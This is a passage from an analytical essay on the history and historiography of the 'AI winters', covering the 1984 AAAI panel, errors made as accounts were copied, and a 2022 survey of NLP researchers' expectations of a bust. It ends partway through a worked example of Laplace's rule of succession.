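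Disappointing results were only one reason for the change. The Reagan administration's budget cuts had already reduced the money available, and Congress wanted products. This pressure hurt the pilot's assistant. One of its two development teams gave a spectacular demonstration in March 1988, but soon after, DARPA ordered the programme to stop experimenting and deliver something ready for an existing aircraft, so the engineers fell back on conservative technology. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", though Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who worked on the project, considered it a failure.

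Other AI work in the initiative did well. By the end of it, researchers had systems running that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and moderate background noise, as DARPA had asked. Roland and Shiman report that the work on speech and on understanding written English beat its numerical targets. DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, but related work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later autonomous vehicles. These results make it hard to argue that the initiative ended because AI had stopped making progress.

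### How long and how wide was the slump?

By 1990, investors and DARPA had both turned away from expert systems, as a conference panel had warned in 1984 they might. The damage to AI's reputation lasted far longer than the crash. At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in English-language texts as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases then fell steeply, with "expert systems" falling faster, and "artificial intelligence" had still not recovered by 2010. No Turing Award went to AI between 1995 and 2010, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

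The gap in the awards is better evidence of AI's standing than of the quality of its research, because the prize often comes decades after the work. Feigenbaum shared the 1994 award, years after the market for his ideas had crashed. Judea Pearl won in 2011, mainly for work he had published by 1988. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award for research on neural networks, some of which they did during the years when no award went to AI.

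AI became a compulsory subject in the model computer science curriculum just as its reputation was declining and the industry around it was failing. The ACM had treated AI as optional in its model degree courses of 1968 and 1978. A 1988 task force made AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science, and the model curriculum of 1991 included AI among ten subjects for every student. It gave AI only nine hours of lectures, the same as databases.

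Companies also continued to deploy AI systems. In 1989 the AAAI started a conference that accepted only papers about systems already in operation. Senator counts 30 papers in the first year, 16 in 1993 and 18 in 1996. The organisers chose how many papers to accept, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to deployment, but they look more like a decline than a disappearance.

The slump may also have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh suspects that other countries may not fit the standard story either, since histories in English have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. Evidence from one country is not enough to settle the question, but it is reason to doubt that the winter was "field-wide", since the best evidence for it comes from English-language books and American institutions.

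### Research under other names

Some researchers dropped the discredited AI label, but many others had never used it. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces many of the abilities of speech-recognition systems to statisticians, electrical engineers and specialists in pattern recognition, who often did not think of themselves as AI researchers. Neural-network researchers had also spent years outside AI, which had defined itself around symbolic methods. The division was still wide in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference. He invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested, Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM*.

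These groups produced some of the most important results of the period. In speech recognition, sounds alone do not identify words. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so a rule-based program needs some understanding of the sentence to choose between them. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek had been using statistics instead since the 1970s. Their program learned from a large body of text how likely one word was to follow another, so it would choose "right" after "turn". Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust actions.

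By 1984 the IBM system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The home dictation programs of the late 1990s grew out of this work. IBM's researchers extended the same approach to machine translation in the late 1980s, two decades after the ALPAC report had ended most American funding for it.

Researchers also learned how to train neural networks with an extra layer, which they had been unable to do in the 1960s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on *backpropagation*. A program using this method compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers at Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten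 digits, first with examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built their technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines.

IBM's speech group and many of the neural-network researchers did not call their work "artificial intelligence" at the time, so a history limited to research under that name would leave them out. Current systems developed directly from their methods. A forecaster who wants to know whether a bust stops the technology from improving should count their work, even though its inventors called it pattern recognition.

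Not every kind of AI advanced, and the lost funding may have done harm. Nobody built the generic expert system that DARPA wanted. Neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s despite their success at reading cheques, and they might have developed sooner with more money and students. But the methods that did advance needed large amounts of computing power and data. Both became much cheaper during the 1990s as businesses and households bought computers for other purposes, and cuts to AI budgets did very little to slow that down.

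## Who first told the story, and how does it reach researchers who were not there?

In 1984, three years before the Lisp machine market collapsed, AI researchers talked about an "AI winter" in a panel discussion at the AAAI's annual conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript, which differs in several ways from the story people now tell about the panel.

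### The 1984 panel

Drew McDermott, the Yale professor who introduced the panel, asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen in the next five years. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed. Japan would give up on its Fifth Generation project. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter".

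McDermott didn't claim to have invented the phrase or say who had. It was probably less than a year old, because scientists had published the theory of nuclear winter only in late 1983. The theory was that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet. Nuclear winter comes up only once in the transcript, in a joke about someone asking McDermott whether it was what happens when governments stop paying for nuclear weapons.

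He is the first person on record as describing an AI winter, but he then said he did not think the scenario "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it". He raised it because older researchers were nervous, and because he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was much more worried. Large companies were starting AI groups, and many of the people in them had read a book about AI but had no real training in it. Schank thought that these groups would produce less than their employers hoped, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the people at DARPA who understood the research. He also feared for the science, because it was easier to join a startup than to build a university laboratory.

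John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon professor who designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support at all. (He shares a surname with Drew McDermott, which has caused trouble since.) He went through four mistaken beliefs that customers might hold:

- AI systems can do almost anything.
- Anyone can build one after a day's training.
- Every project will succeed.
- A finished system never makes mistakes.

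He argued that in each case customers would learn the truth and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems turned out to be useful. An audience member objected that a lot of the money was going to companies that trained people from a single book and did have high expectations.

Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, predicted many failures and a "shakeout" among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought government funding would hold steady or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink instead of bursting.

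Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". He is right about the direction of events, but Drew McDermott's details were too bleak:

| The worst case, for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the land vehicle in 1987 and the initiative's budget fell by about a quarter, but the initiative lasted until 1993 |
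| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan immediately leaves computing | The project missed its main goals but ran until 1992 |
| Every startup fails | Many did, but the four most prominent expert-system companies survived into the 1990s |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments left the field, but DEC still had 59 people maintaining its expert systems in 1989 |
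| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to win, but DARPA's work on speech recognition progressed well |
| Everybody renames their research | Many people did, while others had never called their work AI |

Some of the renaming began in the middle of the boom, so a change of name does not always follow a loss of funding. Someone from a Fortune 50 company told the 1984 panel that their four-person AI group was trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down.

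Ohlander's prediction of a shakeout was a better forecast of what happened to the industry. But he was wrong about government funding, the subject he was best placed to judge. Jack Schwartz began moving DARPA's money away from AI three years later. Schank worried about untrained corporate groups, and Haigh gives a similar reason for the failure of the software market, that most companies could not build the skills they needed. John McDermott was wrong that support would last, but his argument was only about disappointed customers, and cheaper workstations and federal budget cuts did some of the damage.

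### What the veterans remembered

Drew McDermott said the "deep unease" was common among researchers who had been in the field for "more than the last four years or so". They had joined before the expert-system boom. If AI as a whole had no winter in the 1970s, it isn't clear what they were afraid of repeating.

Nobody in the transcript mentions an earlier AI winter, though people bring up particular failures. An audience member asked Ohlander about DARPA's 1970s speech-understanding programme, which people had seen as a failure and which led to a "severe retrenchment" in speech research. Ohlander replied that DARPA had sacrificed the programme to newer things it wanted to do, that most of its AI work had stayed intact, and that the chances of a repeat were "nil".

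This is useful but flawed evidence that DARPA's cuts in the 1970s were narrow. Ohlander admitted that he hadn't been there and was relying on conversations with people who had. He also had a reason to reassure his audience, since his agency funded their research. His account is about as reliable as Hans Moravec's story, also second-hand, of DARPA officials who wanted to teach researchers a lesson, and the two accounts support opposite conclusions.

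Chandrasekaran brought up the collapse of machine translation but rejected the comparison with AI. He said that machine translation had depended on too few ideas and that AI was now much more solid. He preferred to compare AI with biotechnology, whose companies had made claims that sounded incredible five years earlier and had not gone bust.

A mathematician in the audience made the clearest argument from past booms and busts, using examples from mathematics and aerospace rather than AI. In the early 1960s, American universities could not produce enough doctorates in mathematics. By the end of the decade, many new mathematicians could not find jobs in their subject. Aerospace had gone through similar cycles. The mathematician advised AI researchers who lost their jobs to call themselves computer scientists and, if that failed, mathematicians. Today's four-step forecast uses the same reasoning,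 but the mathematician's reference class was high-technology fields in general.

The veterans did remember broken promises. Schank recalled that in about 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much. Schank answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. Ten years later he hadn't done it, and he was no longer sure that fifty would be enough.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had a similar view of the difficulty. In *The State of the Art*, Johnson (1984) describes him sitting with his eyes closed in the same conference's exhibition hall, among salesmen who sounded like carnival barkers. One company's brochure read, "We've built a better brain". McCarthy told Johnson that progress had been slower than he'd hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". He compared AI to genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure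 of DNA.

People who had worked on these problems for ten or twenty years knew how hard they were, and they were watching companies sell solutions to them. That is enough to explain the unease without a forgotten winter. Some of those who had been at MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon probably also remembered losing ARPA money, but nothing said in Austin suggests that they thought of the 1970s as a bust for the whole field.

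### How the 1970s became a winter

For about twenty years after the panel, most people who used the phrase meant a single winter, usually a recent one. The version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* archived in October 2014 includes quotations from people announcing that the winter was over. Raj Reddy was much too early when he told the AAAI in 1988 that "the mythical AI winter may have turned into an AI spring". In 1999 James Hendler and Devika Subramanian wrote of "the AI winter of the past decade", and in 2005 *Computerworld* reported that researchers were emerging from "an 'AI winter'".

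Jim Howe of Edinburgh University used the phrase differently in 1994. He wrote that the Lighthill report had caused "the so-called 'AI Winter'", a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, and to a lesser extent American ones, that lasted for a decade. Howe also described only one winter, but he placed it in the 1970s, and he worked at the university that the report had hurt most.

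Most of the stories about those years come from insider histories. Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993) is the source for Moravec's account of DARPA's anger and the story of the cancelled speech contract. Later histories by Nils Nilsson, Margaret Boden and Michael Wooldridge cover some of the same events. Haigh points out in *Communications of the ACM* that scientists who write about their own fields usually concentrate on ideas and discoveries. The insider histories of AI are instead organized around rises and falls in government funding.

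Failure was also part of the story. Wooldridge recalls telling a colleague that he planned to tell "the story of AI through failed ideas", and she replied that it would be a very long book. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises*, complains that insiders and developers have written most of AI's history from a narrowly American perspective. That may be one reason these books make a funding cut at DARPA look like a global event. He also thinks that people caught up in the present hype hardly discuss the early failures, so he would like more people to hear the story, provided that someone tells it better.

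By 2014 the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* listed "two major winters", in 1974–80 and 1987–93. The support for this count was weak. In a copy of the article from April 2024, a note on the dates quotes two sources, each describing one winter. Howe describes the winter that followed the Lighthill report, and the 2003 edition of a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes one that began soon after 1988. The count of two comes from adding these together. Neither quotation mentions 1974 or 1987, and 1980 appears only as a year when the AI industry was still small.

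Other websites give the number of AI winters and their dates without qualification. Holloway's *The First AI Winter*, part of an online book, says AI funding "declined drastically" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks online summaries have done more than scholarly history to establish the idea of a 1970s winter.

Haigh argues that the decade has a bad reputation because people from the hardest-hit laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. This explanation fits Moravec, who had been at Stanford. It also fits Howe, although his laboratory depended on British funding.

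The 1984 transcript fits less well. Schank had been in AI for twenty years, taught at Yale and was worried about funding, so he had good reason to mention a winter in the 1970s if he remembered one. Instead he spoke fondly of earlier conferences, where people had argued about science rather than whether to sell shares in their companies.

The most likely explanation combines Haigh's two points. Researchers at a few hard-hit laboratories passed on stories about particular cuts, and later writers, who knew what had happened after 1987, called those cuts a winter as well. This explanation is based on a few texts, and someone may find an earlier example of the phrase applied to the 1970s.

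### Textbooks and lectures

Students are most likely to meet the story in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which first appeared in 1995 and quickly became the standard undergraduate textbook. It covers the field's history in the opening chapter, before any of the methods. Russell and Norvig apply the term "AI Winter" only to the failure of many AI companies after 1988. They describe the troubles of the late 1960s and early 1970s, including the Lighthill report, under the heading "A dose of reality" instead. Their use of the term is closer to Haigh's than to Wikipedia's.

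Lecturers have passed on the same version. For years, the opening lecture of CS 188, the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, included a one-slide history of AI that showed a single "AI Winter", from 1988 to 1993. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, so the slide is hardly independent support for his textbook.

Textbooks can also remove an episode from the field's memory. Haigh found AI textbooks from the 1970s by eight authors, all of whom had degrees from MIT or Stanford, where symbolic AI was dominant. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely adopted, never mentioned neural networks. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences, writing that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not met with "any degree of success".

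Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, using an updated edition of Winston's book. As a student he helped write a profile of the university's AI group, whose professor described neural networks as the most recent of the field's few "islands of success". Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that he was startled when he reread this, because he now knew that neural networks were as old as AI. Nobody had told him and his classmates about the earlier work on neural networks, so they did not know that it had collapsed.

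The neural network textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes three waves of research on these networks with two declines in between. Neural networks first lost popularity after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They lost popularity again from the mid-1990s until about 2007, because companies had made promises they could not keep and because rival methods of machine learning were working well. These dates do not match either of the standard AI winters. The second decline began just when Senator says the AI winter ended.

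François Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python*, a popular practical guide, is closer to the standard story and uses it as a warning. In the first edition (2017), Chollet writes that AI has twice gone through intense optimism followed by disappointment and a shortage of money. The first winter came in the 1970s, after Minsky and others had predicted human-level machines within a generation, and the second came in the early 1990s, after companies lost interest in expert systems. He then suggests that the field may be in the optimistic phase of a third cycle. The second edition (2021) repeats the warning. In about a page, readers who came for working code also get a history of two winters and most of the argument for expecting the cycle to repeat.

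These books are less independent than they look. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig lists Goodfellow and Wooldridge among its contributing writers. Bengio co-wrote *Deep Learning* and was a researcher during the second decline it describes. When these accounts agree, it may be because their authors have read, taught or worked with one another.

### The neural-network pioneers' lean years

The best-known survivors of hard times in AI are probably Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. They recall a slump in neural network research that came after the crash in expert systems. In *Deep Learning*, a 2015 review article in *Nature*, they wrote that by the late 1990s neural networks were "largely forsaken by the machine-learning community" and ignored by specialists in computer vision and speech recognition. By their account, interest revived around 2006,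 after a Canadian research institute brought a group of researchers together.

The pioneers' testimony is first-hand, and it agrees with Haigh's account of neural networks as a minority interest until the 2010s. But they are describing a dispute they were losing within machine learning, a field that was doing well as a whole in those years. The researchers who ignored them mostly preferred other learning methods, so the pioneers' lack of support does not show that AI in general was short of money or jobs.

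The two stories also have different morals. In the story of the expert systems, people promised too much, and investors eventually noticed. In the pioneers' story, a small group was right when most of the field was wrong, and it succeeded by persisting. A doctoral student who hears the pioneers' story from a supervisor may conclude that researchers should ignore fashion, but that lesson gives her no reason to expect the present boom to end. If she later reads Chollet, she may well call both stories "AI winter" without noticing that they concern different people and different years.

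### How many winters, and when?

The accounts disagree about both the number of winters and their dates. Some of them count different things, as the table shows.

| Account | Number | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, in McDermott and colleagues (1985) | None so far, one imagined | By about 1989 |
| Howe (1994) | One | About 1973 to 1983 |
| Russell and Norvig (2003) | One | Soon after 1988 |
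| Berkeley's CS 188 slides | One | 1988–93 |
| Wikipedia, October 2014 | Two major, and "several smaller episodes" | 1974–80 and 1987–93 |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) | Two declines, for neural networks only | After 1969, and mid-1990s to about 2007 |
| Chollet (2017) | Two | 1970s, and from the early 1990s |
| Haigh, in Communications of the ACM (2024) | One | Late 1980s, for two decades |
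| Wikipedia, April 2024 | Two major, and "several smaller episodes" | 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 |
| Senator (2026) | Two | Second over by the mid-1990s |

Howe, Russell and Norvig, and Haigh all count one winter, but Howe's had ended before Russell and Norvig's began. Wikipedia's article describes two major winters and lists nine smaller episodes. The nine include the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987 and the cuts to Strategic Computing in 1988, which are parts of the second major winter. Someone who took the list at face value could count eleven winters instead of two, so anyone who wants a base rate has to decide how to count the smaller episodes.

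Wikipedia's end date for the second winter also changed, from 1993 when Haigh wrote his December 2023 column to 2000 by April 2024. By then someone had added a section called "Contrary view", with Haigh's evidence that the field grew throughout the 1970s, but the opening paragraph still listed two major winters.

### Errors in copying

Writers have also changed the story of the 1984 panel as they copied it. In both the 2014 and 2024 versions on Wikipedia, Schank and Marvin Minsky give the warning, and both had lived through "the 'winter' of the 1970s". But Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up in the transcript only because panellist Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had appeared with him at a seminar in New York State that week. Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere at the conference.

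A more recent version of the sentence replaces Minsky with John McDermott. Unlike Minsky, he was there, but he had argued that support for AI would probably survive. Whoever made the change seems to have confused him with Drew McDermott.

The content of the warning has changed too. According to the Wikipedia copy of April 2024, Schank and Minsky said that disappointment "would certainly follow" and described a chain reaction in which pessimism spread from researchers to the press, then led to funding cuts and finally ended serious research. In the transcript, Schank calls the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and describes a chain that runs through company presidents and the Pentagon. The Wikipedia article cites a page in Crevier's history for this passage, so either Crevier or an editor summarising him may have made the mistake.

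Other websites have spread the altered version. A page at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reproduces the sentence about Schank and Minsky almost word for word. On the website AIWS.net, *This week in The History of AI* says that the two warned of a "second AI winter" and that their prediction came true three years later. Nobody on the panel had mentioned an earlier winter, so the word "second" must have been added later.

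These errors make the story seem much better evidence for a forecast than it is. In the transcript, the man who described the winter thought it unlikely, one of his panellists argued that it wouldn't happen, and the DARPA official expected government funding to continue. In the copied version, two survivors of one winter confidently predicted the next, and it came within three years. If that had happened, it would be a good reason to listen when veterans of the 1990s predict a bust today.

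Smaller mistakes do less harm, but they show how rarely people check the originals. Holloway explains nuclear winter as a time when high radiation makes a region uninhabitable, though the theory was about smoke and cold. According to Wikipedia, the British Parliament asked Lighthill for his report, but the request came from the Science Research Council. Haigh himself puts "unlikely" in quotation marks when he describes Drew McDermott's scenario. McDermott's opening remarks do not contain that word, although it is a fair summary of his view.

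The transcript isn't perfect either. In one passage, Chandrasekaran seems to say the opposite of what he meant. He is criticising people who think that AI needs only more of the same, such as faster machines running 30,000 rules, but in the printed text he agrees that faster hardware "could do the trick". Drew McDermott's doubts about the winter are less likely to be a transcription error, because he dismissed both the worst case and the milder version.

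In December 2019 the roboticist Eric Jang posted 21 extracts from the panel on his blog as *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (Jang, 2019). He thought much of the discussion could have been written 35 years later. He credited the transcript to Waldrop, who was only one of the speakers. Because he quoted directly from the transcript, his readers got closer to the original than Wikipedia's did. But two-thirds of the extracts come from Waldrop and Schank, and none come from Drew McDermott or Ohlander. The post's introduction mentions an "AI Winter", but the post leaves out both the panel's description of one and the speaker's opinion that it probably wouldn't happen.

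## How many researchers expect another winter, and where does the expectation come from?

In mid-2022, about three in ten researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, expected a bust within ten years. About six in ten expected one within thirty. Most of these researchers began publishing long after the expert-system crash. Few of them could have learned to expect a winter by living through one, but they may not all have got the idea from the standard story.

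### The 2022 survey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 on 32 opinionated statements. Two predicted an "NLP winter", one within ten years and the other within thirty. The survey defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% from the peak in both funding and job opportunities. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or decline to take a side.

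The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in the previous three years, or about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Of those who took a side, 30% expected a winter within ten years and 62% within thirty. These percentages leave out the many who said they didn't know enough to answer. Only 7% agreed outright with the ten-year statement. The rest of the 30% chose "weakly agree", which the instructions recommended even for people barely leaning that way.

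The threshold is high enough that DARPA's cut of about a quarter to Strategic Computing between 1988 and 1990 would not have met it. But the threshold applies only to NLP, so a collapse like the one in American machine translation after the ALPAC report could count even if the rest of AI kept growing.

These figures are also shares of people, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 3% chance of a winter starting in any given year. The chance of one starting within ten years is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, and within thirty years 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. She would disagree with the first statement and agree with the second, although she expects the yearly risk to stay the same. Two winters in roughly 65 years of AI also works out at about 3% a year, so we would expect the same answers from someone who extrapolates from the standard history. We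 would equally expect them from someone who had never heard of an AI winter but thinks that few research fields stay close to their peak funding for thirty years.

The sample overrepresented people in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members. It underrepresented the Asia-Pacific region, which accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. This could matter a lot because the winter story is mainly about American and British institutions. Researchers in China or South Korea may have a different history in mind, or none.

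Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree. The average guesses were 38% for a winter within ten years and 51% for one within thirty, so people overestimated belief in an early winter and underestimated belief in a later one. According to one theory, when only a well-informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, the correct answer tends to be more popular than people predict. This rule would put the winter between 2032 and 2052, but Michael and colleagues warn against taking it that far because it has a more mixed record on future events. Both errors could also arise because people who are unsure tend to guess close to 50%.

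### Who could remember a winter?

In the preprint of the same paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report when respondents first published on NLP. Only 20% gave a year before 2009, and the earliest was 1985. So no respondent is known to have published on NLP in the 1970s, and very few can have been publishing on it when the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. Nearly all of the 20% worked through some of the slump if Haigh's dating is right. By Senator's dating, almost 15 of their possible starting years, 1985 to 2008, came after the slump had ended.

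Even if all of these early starters expected a winter within thirty years, they would make up at most two-fifths of the respondents who did. About a tenth of respondents gave no year, so the true limit could be somewhat higher. The field as a whole probably had a smaller share of early starters than the sample, which seems to have been unusually senior. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of the sample. Students made up 35%, compared with 53% of ACL members.

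First-hand memory therefore can't account for most of the expectation, although it might still make veterans gloomier than their students. Michael and colleagues calculated how strongly each answer correlated with membership of various groups, including career stages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ten strongest correlations range in size from 0.19 to 0.25, and none involves seniority or the winter statements, so any correlation between those two can be no stronger than about 0.19.

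Even a correlation that small may reflect a large difference between groups. One of the ten correlations, also 0.19, was between being a woman and believing that NLP will need explicit linguistic structure to solve some important problems. 65% of women agreed, compared with 42% of men. The list of correlations doesn't rule out a gap of that size between professors and doctoral students, which would be strong evidence that age or experience matters. Seniority is also a poor indicator of who remembers a winter, because someone who first published in 2010 could easily have been a professor by 2022 without having worked through one, by either set of dates.

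### Reasons that need no history

The survey's authors suggest three reasons why someone might expect an NLP winter:

- Innovation could stall.
- A few rich industrial laboratories could monopolise the ability to advance the field.
- NLP could stop being distinct from the rest of AI.

A researcher could believe any of these without ever having heard of Lighthill or Lisp machines.

Only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. About seven in ten thought researchers were concentrating too much on scale, and two-thirds thought that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value. Doubts about scale don't seem to explain much of the disagreement over a winter, though someone with these opinions might well expect a stall and then a bust. The preprint by Michael and colleagues lists the twenty strongest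 correlations between statements in different parts of the questionnaire, the weakest of which is 0.28, and none of them involves the winter statements.

Many respondents also feared monopoly. More than four in five expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, and about three-quarters thought private firms had too much influence. A shift of money from universities to companies is not strictly a winter, because companies fund research too. But 73% of the respondents were academics, and some may have been thinking of grants and university jobs.

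Some respondents said that NLP might merge with other kinds of AI. Jobs and grants labelled "NLP" could then halve while the same people did much the same work under another name, as the staff of the renamed laboratory in the first section did. This explanation looks more plausible now than it did in 2022, because NLP researchers have moved many of their papers to general machine-learning conferences.

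Researchers could also extrapolate from recent upheavals. Anyone who began in 2010 had seen neural networks displace older statistical methods, and then large pretrained models displace many of the specialised networks. Funding continued through both changes of method, but a person whose expertise has gone out of date twice in twelve years may feel insecure even without knowing about the earlier winters.

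Finally, Michael and colleagues think their results reflect something between sincere belief and signalling, so some answers may not have been ordinary forecasts. A researcher could agree that a winter was coming mainly to show that they were tired of hype.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after the survey closed. Quanta Magazine's (2025) oral history, based on interviews with 19 NLP researchers, describes how the growth and power of large language models took many people in the field entirely by surprise. So most respondents in 2022 did not know how large the boom would become.

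The boom could have moved their expectations either way. Success might have persuaded some of them that the money would last. But the survey defined a winter as a fall from the peak, and a higher peak leaves more room to fall. If funding for NLP tripled after 2022 and then halved, the field would be in a winter by this definition but would still have one and a half times as much money as when the respondents answered.

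It is also unclear whether anyone has asked researchers the same question since. The research organisation AI Impacts released a much larger survey in January 2024, with more than 2,700 respondents. According to TIME's profile of Katja Grace, who led the survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to perform 39 tasks and rated their concern about 11 harmful scenarios. Those answers don't show what respondents expected to happen to funding and jobs, because someone could expect AI to master all 39 tasks within a few years and still think that investors have paid far too much for it.

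### Living through a crash and hearing about one

Economists have studied a similar question about the stock market. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested the popular belief that people who lived through the Great Depression avoided financial risk afterwards. They used data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which records what American households earn and own.

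For each household they calculated an "experienced return", which *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes as a weighted average of past returns. An invented example shows why it differs with age. Suppose stocks returned 10% a year for decades and then nothing for the last ten years, and the weights decline in a straight line from the most recent year back to the year of birth. The bad decade gets about 56% of the weight for a 30-year-old and 31% for a 60-year-old. Their experienced returns are therefore about 4.4% and 6.9%, although both could look up the same figures.

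Malmendier and Nagel found that people with low experienced stock returns:

- said they were less willing to take financial risks;
- were less likely to own stocks;
- put a smaller share of their liquid assets into stocks if they did own some;
- were more pessimistic about future returns.

People who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, so they seem to have learned something more specific than general pessimism. Recent experience had a stronger effect, but early experience still mattered decades later. In the working paper, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) use this to explain why relatively few young households held stocks in the early 1980s, after a poor decade for the market, and why relatively many did in the late 1990s, after a boom.

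This is good evidence that hearing about a crash affects people less than living through one. Young investors in the late 1990s could have read about 1929 as easily as anyone else. If reading affected people as much as experience does, differences in experienced returns should not have mattered, but they did. The study doesn't rule out some effect from stories, however. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for the year each household answered, which removes anything that influenced everyone equally that year. If stories about the Depression had made every American a little more cautious in 1995, their method would not have detected it.

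If researchers behave like these investors, people who joined AI after 2012 should be more confident about its funding than veterans are, because the newcomers have seen only growth. The NLP survey doesn't contradict this, since the veterans may have been even more pessimistic than the newcomers. But most respondents expected an eventual winter, and few can have based that expectation on experience. Either the story had persuaded some of them, or they had reasons like those the survey suggests, and quite possibly both.

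What people have been taught may also change what they learn from experience. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted whether they owned stocks if they were raised in West Germany, but not if they were raised in East Germany, where political education was very different. The two groups differed in many other ways, so schooling may not be the reason. Still, we shouldn't assume that everyone who lived through AI's lean years drew the same lesson from them.

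### Has the memory changed what researchers do?

AI researchers have been cautious in some documented cases, but it is hard to show that the memory of a bust was the cause. Drew McDermott in 1984, and Senator and Chollet more recently, warned of busts to encourage restraint in others, but nobody has measured whether they succeeded.

Avoiding the label "AI" is weak evidence too. The corporate group that wanted to drop it in 1984 did not mention any earlier bust, and researchers who avoided it in the 1990s could have done so just to win grants.

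Expecting a winter may not change what a researcher does. A doctoral student who thinks one will come in the 2040s has time to finish her degree and build a career first. The survey also could not reach people who had left NLP, or never joined it, because they feared a bust. If the memory of past winters has its largest effect on career choices, a survey of active researchers is poorly suited to measuring it.

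No study appears to have isolated the effect of the winter story on either beliefs or conduct. A simple experiment could at least test its effect on beliefs. Each researcher would read a short text, chosen at random, about either the AI winters or an unrelated part of computing history, and then estimate the chance that AI funding will halve within ten years. If the group that read about the winters averaged 40% and the other group 30%, the reminder would have added ten percentage points. The story's full effect could be larger, because many people in the other group would have heard it already.

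## How much can two or three past busts prove?

Two past busts make another one a serious possibility. They are far too few to make it certain, and they give very little evidence about when it would come. The probability depends on how a forecaster calculates it from two cases, and the usual method is more than two hundred years old.

### The rule of succession

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strongly to expect an event that has happened every time so far. His example was the sunrise. His formula, the *rule of succession*, adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of times it could have happened. For AI it reads:

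(busts + 1) / (booms + 2)

In the standard history, both past AI booms ended in busts, so the formula gives a (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75% chance that the present boom will too, compared with 100% if we used the raw frequency of two out of two.

An invented example shows where the extra one and two come from. Imagine 5,000 research fields of five kinds, which differ in how often a boom ends in a bust, from rarely to nearly always. Every field has had two booms and is now in a third.

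| Chance that a boom ends in a bust | Fields of this kind | Fields with two busts in two booms | Of those, fields whose third boom also ends in a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 90 | 27 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 490 | 343 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 810 | 729 |
| All | 5,000 | 1,650 | 1,225 |

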